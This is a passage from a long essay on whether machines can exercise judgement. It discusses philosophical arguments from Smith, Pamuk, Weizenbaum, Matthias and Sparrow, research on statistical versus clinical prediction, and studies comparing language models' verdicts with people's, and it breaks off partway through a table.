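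Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends a version of this position, arguing that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. On that view, engineers could not build a machine that understands language and add caring afterwards, because the machine could not understand language without caring. The view is coherent, but a machine's correct translations could not count as evidence against it.

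### Three theses and a machine that is always right

People often confuse Smith and Haugeland's claim that machines lack judgement with two other claims. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not leave certain decisions to machines, even if machines could make them. The philosophers Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and that there may be no person who is responsible either.

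An imaginary machine that always gives the right verdict helps separate these theses. It sends a patient home only when the best possible doctor, with all the facts, would do the same. If judgement means reaching a verdict on a case that no stated rule settles, this machine has it. By Smith's definition, it has at least a large part of judgement, because it must be able to tell appearance from reality. Otherwise it would miss swapped patients and faulty readings, and would not always be right. Only one part of Smith's case would remain, the claim that nothing matters to the machine.

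### Pamuk's objections to Smith

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's standard is an ideal which people often fail to meet. Smith admits this, but replies that people's complaints about the state of public debate show that they still recognise the standard. Pamuk does not find that reassuring. If people often judge badly, their ability to judge well is a poor reason for always keeping a person in charge.

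Pamuk is also wary of definitions that change as machines improve. In the 18th and 19th centuries, people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed calculation as mindless. She thinks something similar is happening now, as writers define intelligence by whatever AI cannot yet do. Her suspicion is reasonable, though people can also learn from a machine that a skill they admired was less important than they had thought.

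Pamuk's most practical objection is to Smith's view that, until machines are genuinely intelligent, people should use them only when prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data and every step of inference. She would instead compare how often people and machines make mistakes in a given kind of decision, and how bad the mistakes are. Suppose that in 1,000 discharge decisions, doctors who care about their patients make 60 serious mistakes and a machine that cares about nothing makes 40. Smith's distinction does not show that the hospital should prefer the doctors. Pamuk concedes that her wish to weigh mistakes this way may itself reflect the influence of algorithmic thinking that Smith feared.

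Smith also does not say how to tell which tasks need judgement. Pamuk finds a possible answer in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, which is that political decisions need judgement while purely technical ones need only reckoning. However, people disagree about which decisions are technical. The cut-off in the hospital's points system looks statistical, but it also determines how much risk patients bear so that the hospital can free beds.

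Pamuk adds that institutions were replacing judgement with calculation long before AI. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, fear that AI will make people mistake reckoning for judgement, but one of their own examples supports her. They write that during the Covid-19 pandemic some countries kept questioning the data and weighing the social costs of restrictions, while in others the measures were determined by figures such as the virus's reproduction number and the health system's capacity. A government can replace judgement with a number without using AI, so banning AI would not by itself bring judgement back.

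### Conscious feeling or stable aims

Whether a machine could meet Smith's standard depends on what commitment is. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and how it affects other mental states and behaviour. On this view, a doctor is committed to her patient's recovery if she keeps pursuing it despite obstacles, notices when she is failing and changes what she does. Anything with the same behaviour and dispositions would also be committed, whatever it was made of.

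Commitment requires quite a rich pattern of dispositions. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, draws on the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami to show why a simple disposition is not enough. Someone may be disposed to become addicted to social media without being committed to using it. A person can also be committed to fighting climate change while doing too little about it, as long as they accept criticism and are prepared to do better.

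Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitment, which he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity if it changes its way of thinking when its internal limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as its resources allow. For example, a committed doctor who knows that her memory is failing at the end of a double shift writes everything down and asks a colleague to check the dose, while a less committed doctor carries on as before. The more strain it takes to stop a system from adapting in this way, the stronger its commitment. An advantage of the test is that researchers could apply it without first finding beliefs inside a machine. It may be too generous, though, because a chess program that adjusted its search perfectly whenever it ran short of memory would apparently count as committed to winning, and many people would say that it was merely well designed.

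They might say the chess program lacks commitment because it lacks feeling. But Smith did not think commitment was purely emotional, and Keer quotes him rejecting the idea that reason is detached and all caring comes from emotion. People also stay committed when they feel nothing, as a mother in a dreamless sleep is still committed to her children. One can reply that she would feel something if she woke and found them in danger, so commitment may require the ability to feel.

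Evidence from brain injury shows that emotion matters to human judgement. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot scored normally or better on intelligence tests and could reason about his options, but he showed little emotion, made ruinous decisions about money and work, and could spend hours on trivial choices.

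It is less clear that the feeling has to be conscious. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and to avoid them, before they could explain what was wrong with them. This suggested that bodily signals can guide a choice without conscious knowledge. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that they knew more about the decks than the original study had reported. Even if emotion is essential in people, a machine might have another way to give weight to what matters and end deliberation.

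Stable aims are easier to look for than feelings, and language models have a poor record on them. Isaac Kohane's model argued for the short boy's treatment or against paying for it, depending on whose view he asked it to take. A lawyer also argues for whichever side hires her, but she keeps her own opinion and will refuse some clients. Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that present training gives models only "shallow alignment". They learn to refuse certain requests but cannot reason through a conflict between two norms, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and attackers exploit this.

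If judgement needs only stable aims and a readiness to correct mistakes, engineers might be able to fix the faults in current models. If it needs conscious feeling, better behaviour would not show that a machine can judge, because researchers have no agreed way to detect feeling in a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute to Smith after his death, that chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She adds, "At least that's my view", and that caution seems right. A more hopeful essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that people might in time make computers give a damn by building in a sensitivity to finitude and time. But a program that shuts down when it fails would have something at stake only if shutting down mattered to it, which again raises the question of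 whether a machine can feel.

### From "predicts the next word" to "does not evaluate"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the way language models work shows that they do not judge. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The researchers describe this as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities. Because the process ranks continuations by likelihood and does not mark any as true, they conclude that a model does not evaluate what it writes.

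They list seven "fault lines" between people and language models: grounding in perception, parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (judging how sure one is) and values. For example, they say that a model reading a transcript may miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens", which a listener would hear in the speaker's voice.

The inference from "it predicts words" to "it does not evaluate" is weaker than it looks. "Predicts the next token" describes a model's output, but very little of how the model works out the probabilities. A calculator that showed its answer one digit at a time would be predicting the next digit, but it would still be multiplying. A model also could not look the probabilities up in a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable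 universe. The network therefore has to calculate the probabilities for nearly every text it processes, and any evaluation would happen in that calculation, which the picture of a walk on a graph leaves out.

Experiments can therefore test whether the calculation involves anything like evaluation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question as whether models rely on superficial statistics or on internal structures sophisticated enough to compare with human understanding. One well-known experiment points to internal structures. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could use the network's internal activity to work out which discs were on which squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different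 position, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The network had learned to keep track of the board because that helped it predict moves.

Othello is a simple game, and finding a model's belief about a patient would be much harder. Fleig-Goldstein reviews attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity and finds them unconvincing. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such methods failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. This counts against confident claims that models have beliefs, but models may still have beliefs that researchers cannot find.

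Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models lack metacognition entirely and "must always produce an output". A model must produce some text, but that text can withhold a verdict, as "I can't tell from these notes" does. They regard such sentences as mere wording, with no inner signal of doubt behind them. Researchers can test this by checking whether models express doubt more often when they are wrong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were correct. The larger models' estimates were informative. Models also estimated whether they would know an answer at all, but did so less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before it was trained to follow instructions, and matched it less well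 afterwards. So at least some false confidence comes from this later training, not from next-word prediction alone.

The argument also leaves out a change in training. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that generation aims at fitting a distribution of text, not at being correct. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when its final answer was right. Such a model still produces one token at a time, but its training favoured correct answers over merely typical ones. GPT-6 Astra's notes on how objects in unfamiliar games affected one another also count against the claim that models build no causal account of a situation.

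None of this shows that a language model cares about anything, so the fault lines of motivation and value may well be real. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry about what they call "Epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. They say that this harm persists even when the answers are accurate. But the man with the chest infection also takes his doctor's word without working through the evidence, and nobody thinks that this harms him. They would reply that his doctor has evaluated the evidence and a model has not. Their worry therefore depends on the claim that models do not evaluate evidence, which the experiments put in doubt.

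### Decisions that machines ought not to make

Weizenbaum's thesis is about which tasks people ought to give computers, and it does not depend on any claim about how machines work. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation by simple tricks, and he was troubled that users thought it intelligent. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he reported that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum did not reply by naming any such knowledge. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage in which he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. He says that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would reach their answers "on bases no human being should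 be willing to accept".

Suppose a program predicts perfectly which prisoners will commit another crime, using their postcodes and their parents' incomes. A parole board could accept that every prediction is correct and still refuse to keep a man in prison because of his address. Because the objection is to the program's grounds, evidence of its accuracy cannot answer it. Assessing the objection requires evidence about what those grounds are and an argument about which grounds are acceptable. The objection would be much weaker against a machine that decided on the same grounds as a good judge and could show that it had.

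Weizenbaum also wrote that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument depends on machines lacking judgement, so it would not apply to a wise machine.

Refusing to use a machine that decides better than people do leaves some people worse off. If the machine would decide 95 discharges in 100 correctly and the doctors 85, reserving the decision for doctors harms ten patients in every 100, and someone has to explain what those patients get in return. In a criminal trial, the defendant gets a judgement from people who, like Chakravarti's jurors, can imagine themselves in his place, and those who punish him may owe him that. It is much harder to say what a patient gains when a person rather than a machine measures a cyst on a scan. Weizenbaum's thesis is more plausible for some decisions than for others, and each legal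 rule that reserves a decision for people needs its own defence.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias began from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling a machine requires some ability to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine can test it and describe how it behaves, and an operator who ignores the description is to blame for the result. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then does harm, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

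Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose its own targets, and the officer who sent it did not order the attack, which leaves only the machine to hold responsible. Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish only a being that can suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

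Conscious feeling matters more to responsibility than to judgement. If responsibility means deserving to suffer for a wrong, a machine without feelings cannot have it, however well it decides. On Fleig-Goldstein's less demanding account, a responsible agent holds commitments, can recognise that it has broken them and responds appropriately. A machine might meet these conditions. At present, he says, a malfunctioning thermostat calls for repair rather than moral condemnation.

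Both arguments may assume that responsibility requires more control than it does. A dog's owner cannot predict each bite, but she can answer for her choice to keep the dog and let it off the lead. The law often makes employers pay for harm that their staff do at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong. A hospital that lets an unpredictable machine discharge patients has likewise made a choice that it can answer for, and a legislature could make it pay for the harm. That would close the gap for compensation. There may still be nobody who deserves blame, and in practice blame may fall on whichever employee was supposed to check the output. But nobody deserves blame for some harms, and Matthias and Sparrow need to show why harm from machines should always be different. Sparrow's reason is specific to war, where people set out to kill and owe their enemies an account of it.

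The evidence on this thesis is partly technical, such as how far makers can predict what their machines will do, and partly legal. If a machine's verdicts were always right, most of the wrongs anyone could be blamed for would disappear, so the gap would matter much less in practice. But the machine would be no more responsible than before, and people would still want someone to answer to them, because a correct decision can end badly. If the man had a 2% chance of dying at home and a 4% chance of dying in hospital, sending him home was right. If he died there anyway, his daughter could ask why he was not in a hospital bed. The machine might give her an accurate explanation, but Parsons and Rodman would say she is owed a doctor who made the decision and will stand by it.

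## When a formula copies an expert's judgement

Weighing evidence is the part of the doctor's work that is easiest to compare with a machine's, because researchers can wait and see which prediction was right. Such comparisons go back to the 1920s. The machine was usually a formula that a clerk could work out on paper, and in most studies it predicted at least as well as the experts.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

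The researchers give an expert and a formula the same facts about each case, then compare both sets of predictions with what happened. In clinical prediction, the expert combines the facts in their head or in discussion with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure combines them, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. The comparison tests only how the facts are combined. People may have gathered those facts, and some can be human judgements, such as a nurse's rating of how confused a patient seems.

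Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, brought the question to wide attention with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about 20 comparisons of experts' predictions with a formula's, on matters such as parole, college grades and recovery from mental illness. The formula was at least as accurate in almost all of them. In one, which Theodore Sarbin published in 1943, counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students. Sarbin's formula used only each student's school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both figures, further test results and an interview with the student, yet were no more accurate.

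*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

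Later reviews also found that formulas had an advantage. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for formulas in the most stringent set of studies. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring, where formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than people who combined the same kind of information by judgement. A typical advantage of 10% is modest, but if experts are expensive, a formula is the better choice even when it only matches them.

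One well-known experiment seemed to show that formulas have little advantage over people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, was right 65% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repeat of the experiment in which people and algorithms again performed about equally under the original conditions, but algorithms did better on three other sets of data. The gap was widest when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right. Real judges rarely get such quick feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict.

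### Fitting a formula to the expert

An ordinary statistical formula is fitted to records of past outcomes, but often nobody has kept them. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) describes a colleague at a suicide prevention centre who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened to them. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the colleague's estimates instead.

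The expert first judges many cases, each described by the same list of figures. For the man with the chest infection and 300 patients like him, the list might give age, breathing rate, number of tablets and whether the patient lives alone, and the doctor would rate each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the figures as close as possible to her ratings. The formula might add half a point for each year of age and eight points for living alone. Building it doesn't require knowing which patients got worse. The hospital can then use the formula in place of the doctor's rating for new patients.

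Such a copy can do better than the doctor because it is more consistent. She gets tired, bored and distracted, and might give the same patient 40 on Monday and 55 on Friday. These lapses largely cancel out over 300 patients, so they have little effect on the weights, and the formula gives the same patient the same score every time. But the copy loses any skill that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, the doctor may worry about a patient's living alone only when he is also muddled about his tablets. The copy does better than the doctor only if it gains more from consistency than it loses in skill.

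### The lens model equation

Kenneth Hammond and colleagues worked out an equation for this in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker put it in the form that Goldberg used. People call it the lens model because it treats the facts about a case as a lens through which the expert sees the outcome:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relationship.

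- **r** is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between their verdicts and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the facts that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are by this method.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts those verdicts. It measures how closely the expert behaves like a formula.
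- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the expert gives the facts roughly the right relative weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums miss. It is positive if the expert tends to go above their own formula in cases where the outcome is also worse than the best formula predicts.

In a regression, what each weighted sum misses is uncorrelated with the facts that went into it. The expert's verdicts can therefore agree with the outcomes only through the weighted sums or through what the sums miss, and the equation adds the two together. The copy follows its own formula exactly, so its Rs is 1, the second term disappears, and its score is G·Re.

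For an expert with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.1, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504, and the second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.043. The expert therefore scores about 0.55, while the copy scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The copy gains 0.126 by applying the expert's weights with perfect consistency and loses the 0.043 that came from skill beyond the weighted sum, so it scores about 0.08 higher.

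The gain shrinks to zero as Rs approaches 1, because an expert who behaves exactly like a formula has no inconsistency to remove. It also disappears if the expert is good enough at judging what the formula misses. In this example, the expert would match the copy if C were about 0.29 and outperform it if C were higher. A low Rs can mean that the expert is erratic, or that they follow a complicated method fairly consistently. To tell which, researchers have to show the expert some of the same cases twice.

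### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

Goldberg tested the idea on a task where the correct answers were available, using data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic. The task should have suited them, because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores that simple addition would miss.

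The copy was more accurate than the original for 25 of the 29 psychologists. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated 0.31. Goldberg also fitted copies to about 86 profiles at a time and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining 775, and 72% of the copies were still more accurate.

His average figures for the terms of the equation (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08) show where the difference came from. The copy's perfect consistency added about 0.07, and the skill it failed to capture subtracted about 0.05. So the psychologists were partly right about themselves. They did pick up something in the patterns, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this skill raised it.

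When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, a formula that copied the average did no better than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35), because averaging had already cancelled most of the individual lapses. The average also did better than the typical copy of a single psychologist, so a hospital that can get several opinions on every patient may do better to average them than to copy one doctor. Neither method removes a mistake that all the experts share. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, well above both the average and its copy.

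### How much of the expert is in the copy

The copy's success suggests that it captures the expert's sense of how much each fact matters. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by replacing the expert's weights with random ones. He and Bernard Corrigan kept only the direction of each fact, such as that higher test scores point to better grades, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task. They also tried giving every fact the same weight, after putting all the figures on a common scale. The results, as correlations with the true outcomes, were:

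| Task | Expert | Copy of expert | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, as judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, as judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

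Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better in every task. This is because moderate changes in the weights barely alter how a formula ranks people. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. The copy's success therefore depended little on exactly how the expert weighted the facts. It had to use the right facts, count each in the right direction, and add them consistently. It reproduced many of the expert's verdicts without reproducing how the expert reached them.

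Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding facts but bad at combining them. A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn shows both. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

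Dawes knew of one published exception, from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and the formulas that copied them classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. When he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. Dawes added that using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

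### Judges and bail

Most of these studies used small samples and simple sums. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a trained algorithm on about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision only on whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained their algorithm mainly to predict that. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The judges could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers.

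In one simulation, ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions either reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mostly means failing to appear in court. Violent crime and racial disparities in jailing also fell. Part of the gain came from defendants the algorithm rated as very risky. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

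These figures are predictions. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, researchers cannot check which of them was right, because nobody knows what he would have done if released. They could assume he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but the judge may have jailed him because of something the record leaves out, such as threats he made in the courtroom.

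Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because the two see similar defendants, the researchers can have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are on record. The algorithm also did better in this check, but the check can only test jailing more people than a lenient judge does. The headline figures still depend on estimates for defendants whom every judge might have jailed, and they assume that courts follow the algorithm's ranking.

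### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but any sensible person who heard about this one would disregard the prediction at once.

The objection concerns facts that the expert knows and the formula lacks, but the basic comparison excludes such facts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring only on average. Under those conditions, the expert can do little better than the formula. Imagine 100 patients with identical records, of whom 90 would do well at home. A formula that sends them all home is right 90 times. A doctor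 who sees only the same records and keeps ten patients in has no basis for choosing which ten, so on average she is right 82 times. If she knows something decisive about individual patients, she could be right all 100 times. But she does better than the formula only if more than half of the patients she keeps in would have got worse at home.

Experts often fail to meet that standard. In a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and make more predictions wrong than they correct. Extra information does sometimes help. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl count only eight of the 136 studies in which the clinicians were clearly more accurate, and in seven of those the clinicians had more information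 than the formula. But Sarbin's counsellors also had more information, and it didn't help them.

The bail data allow a more direct test, because the judges had seen each defendant and the algorithm had not. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with the psychologists, and it outperformed the judges. If the judges had made good use of what they saw in court, the model should have done worse, because it lacked that information. On balance, whatever moved judges away from their usual practice seems to have made their predictions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better and were more likely to use relevant private information.

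A real broken leg is certain, rare and almost decisive. Most of what the doctor knows about the man with the chest infection is less conclusive. His wife's death and his confusion over the tablets make trouble at home more likely, but such patients often manage, and the evidence suggests doctors tend to give such facts too much weight. If the hospital recorded bereavement and confusion for every patient, a formula could learn how much they matter. Someone would still have to notice them and think of adding them to the list, and according to Dawes, experts are most useful for this.

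### What the formula leaves to people

A formula predicts whatever outcome its makers choose, and they can choose badly. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as less in need. It predicted costs accurately, but costs were the wrong thing to predict. Judges in bail cases face a similar choice, because a court concerned mainly with violence needs a different prediction from one concerned with missed hearings.

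Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the formula gives the man a 15% chance of getting seriously worse at home. If sending home a patient who then gets worse is nine times as bad as admitting one who would have been fine, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 10%, so he stays. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, so he goes home. More data on chest infections would make the 15% estimate more accurate, but would not settle whether the ratio should be nine or four.

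Dawes describes a case where people separated the two kinds of question. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping an attacker, causing serious injury and endangering bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council adopted it.

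Denver was lucky that one of the bullets was better than the standard bullet on every count. The doctor has no such option, and it is partly up to the man how much his wish to go home should count against a 15% risk.

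## How closely language models match human judgements

Unlike a formula, which can use only facts that someone has converted into numbers, a language model can read a doctor's notes directly. It can also answer questions that a guideline leaves open, such as whether a neighbour who calls on Tuesdays counts as support. Often no later event will show who was right, so researchers compare the model's answers with people's.

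These comparisons test four different things. Suppose 20 doctors read the notes on the man with the chest infection, and 13 would admit him. A model gives the same verdict as most doctors if it also admits him. It has the same spread of verdicts if it admits him in about 13 of 20 runs, rather than in all 20. It has the same reasons if it admits him because of the muddle over his tablets, as the doctors do, and not just because he is 81. It is steady if its verdict stays the same when someone changes his surname, or asks whether he should stay in hospital instead of whether he should go home. Both models and people can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

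### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two judges agree can mislead, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose a doctor and a model each decide 100 cases, and each sends 50 patients home. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both send a patient home in about 25 cases and both admit in about 25, so they would agree 50% of the time. In fact they agree 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far they have got from chance towards perfect agreement:

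κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The same 90% agreement is less impressive if both of them send 90 of every 100 patients home. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44.

Many studies report a correlation instead, which can hide a constant difference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that marks every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. Its marks rise and fall with theirs, so the correlation is 0.95, but kappa is only 0.45. Neither measure shows whether the people's marks were correct.

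### From marking answers to advising executives

Han and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia had 54 models mark 1,994 answers to questions. Three trained people had marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the average agreement between pairs of them, measured by kappa, was 0.80. For 23 of the models, agreement with the people fell within the normal range of agreement between people. Four more agreed with the people more closely than the people agreed with one another. This can happen when a model makes fewer of the individual lapses that make people disagree, as Goldberg's formulas did. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four models are more reliable or have oversimplified the task.

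This task requires little judgement because the marker has the correct answer. The human markers also had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial period before they could start, which would have made their marking more consistent. The "normal range" is uncertain because it comes from only three pairings of markers.

Models agree much less with people when the task draws on a person's own opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Americans wrote their opinions on a public question and then rated a machine-written summary of other people's views. They rated how well it represented their own opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Models were then given each person's opinion and the summary, and tried to predict that person's ratings. The correlation between a general-purpose model's ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4.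 A small model that the researchers trained on 3,600 of the ratings reached about 0.48. It is hard to judge how poor these figures are, because only one person gave each rating and nobody knows how well a second person could have guessed it.

Business advice combines personal opinion with professional standards. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, asked 47 experienced professionals to write 413 problems based on cases they had worked on. Each problem came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had produced it. An answer passed if it covered 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and practicality. Claude Fable 5 passed on 56.9% of the problems, GPT-5.5 on 51.3% and Mistral Large on 18.4%. The professionals also answered 33 of their own problems,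 and 92.4% of these answers passed.

The true gap is probably smaller, because each problem had to be hard for a machine before it could enter the test. Its writer revised it about 30 times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60% of the checklist. The experts who wrote answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. The graders had quite different standards. Two experts' quality scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, although they agreed better about the checklist (0.52). The models dated from 2026, so the test is more current than most, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which could well score higher on these problems.

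### A narrower spread

If doctors split 13 to 7 over a patient, a model that always gives the majority verdict doesn't show that they disagreed. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, looked for this loss of disagreement in law, where many duties depend on what is "reasonable". They asked roughly 250 people what amount would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They put the same questions to 26 models, 20 times each.

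The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's. But the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and usually the models' answers were closer together. Patel and colleagues measured spread by the typical distance of an answer from the middle answer of its group. Of the 22 questions for which they list this distance, it was smaller for the models on 13, larger on five and equal on four. Five of the questions show how varied the pattern is:

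| Question | People's middle answer | Models' middle answer | Typical distance, people | Typical distance, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
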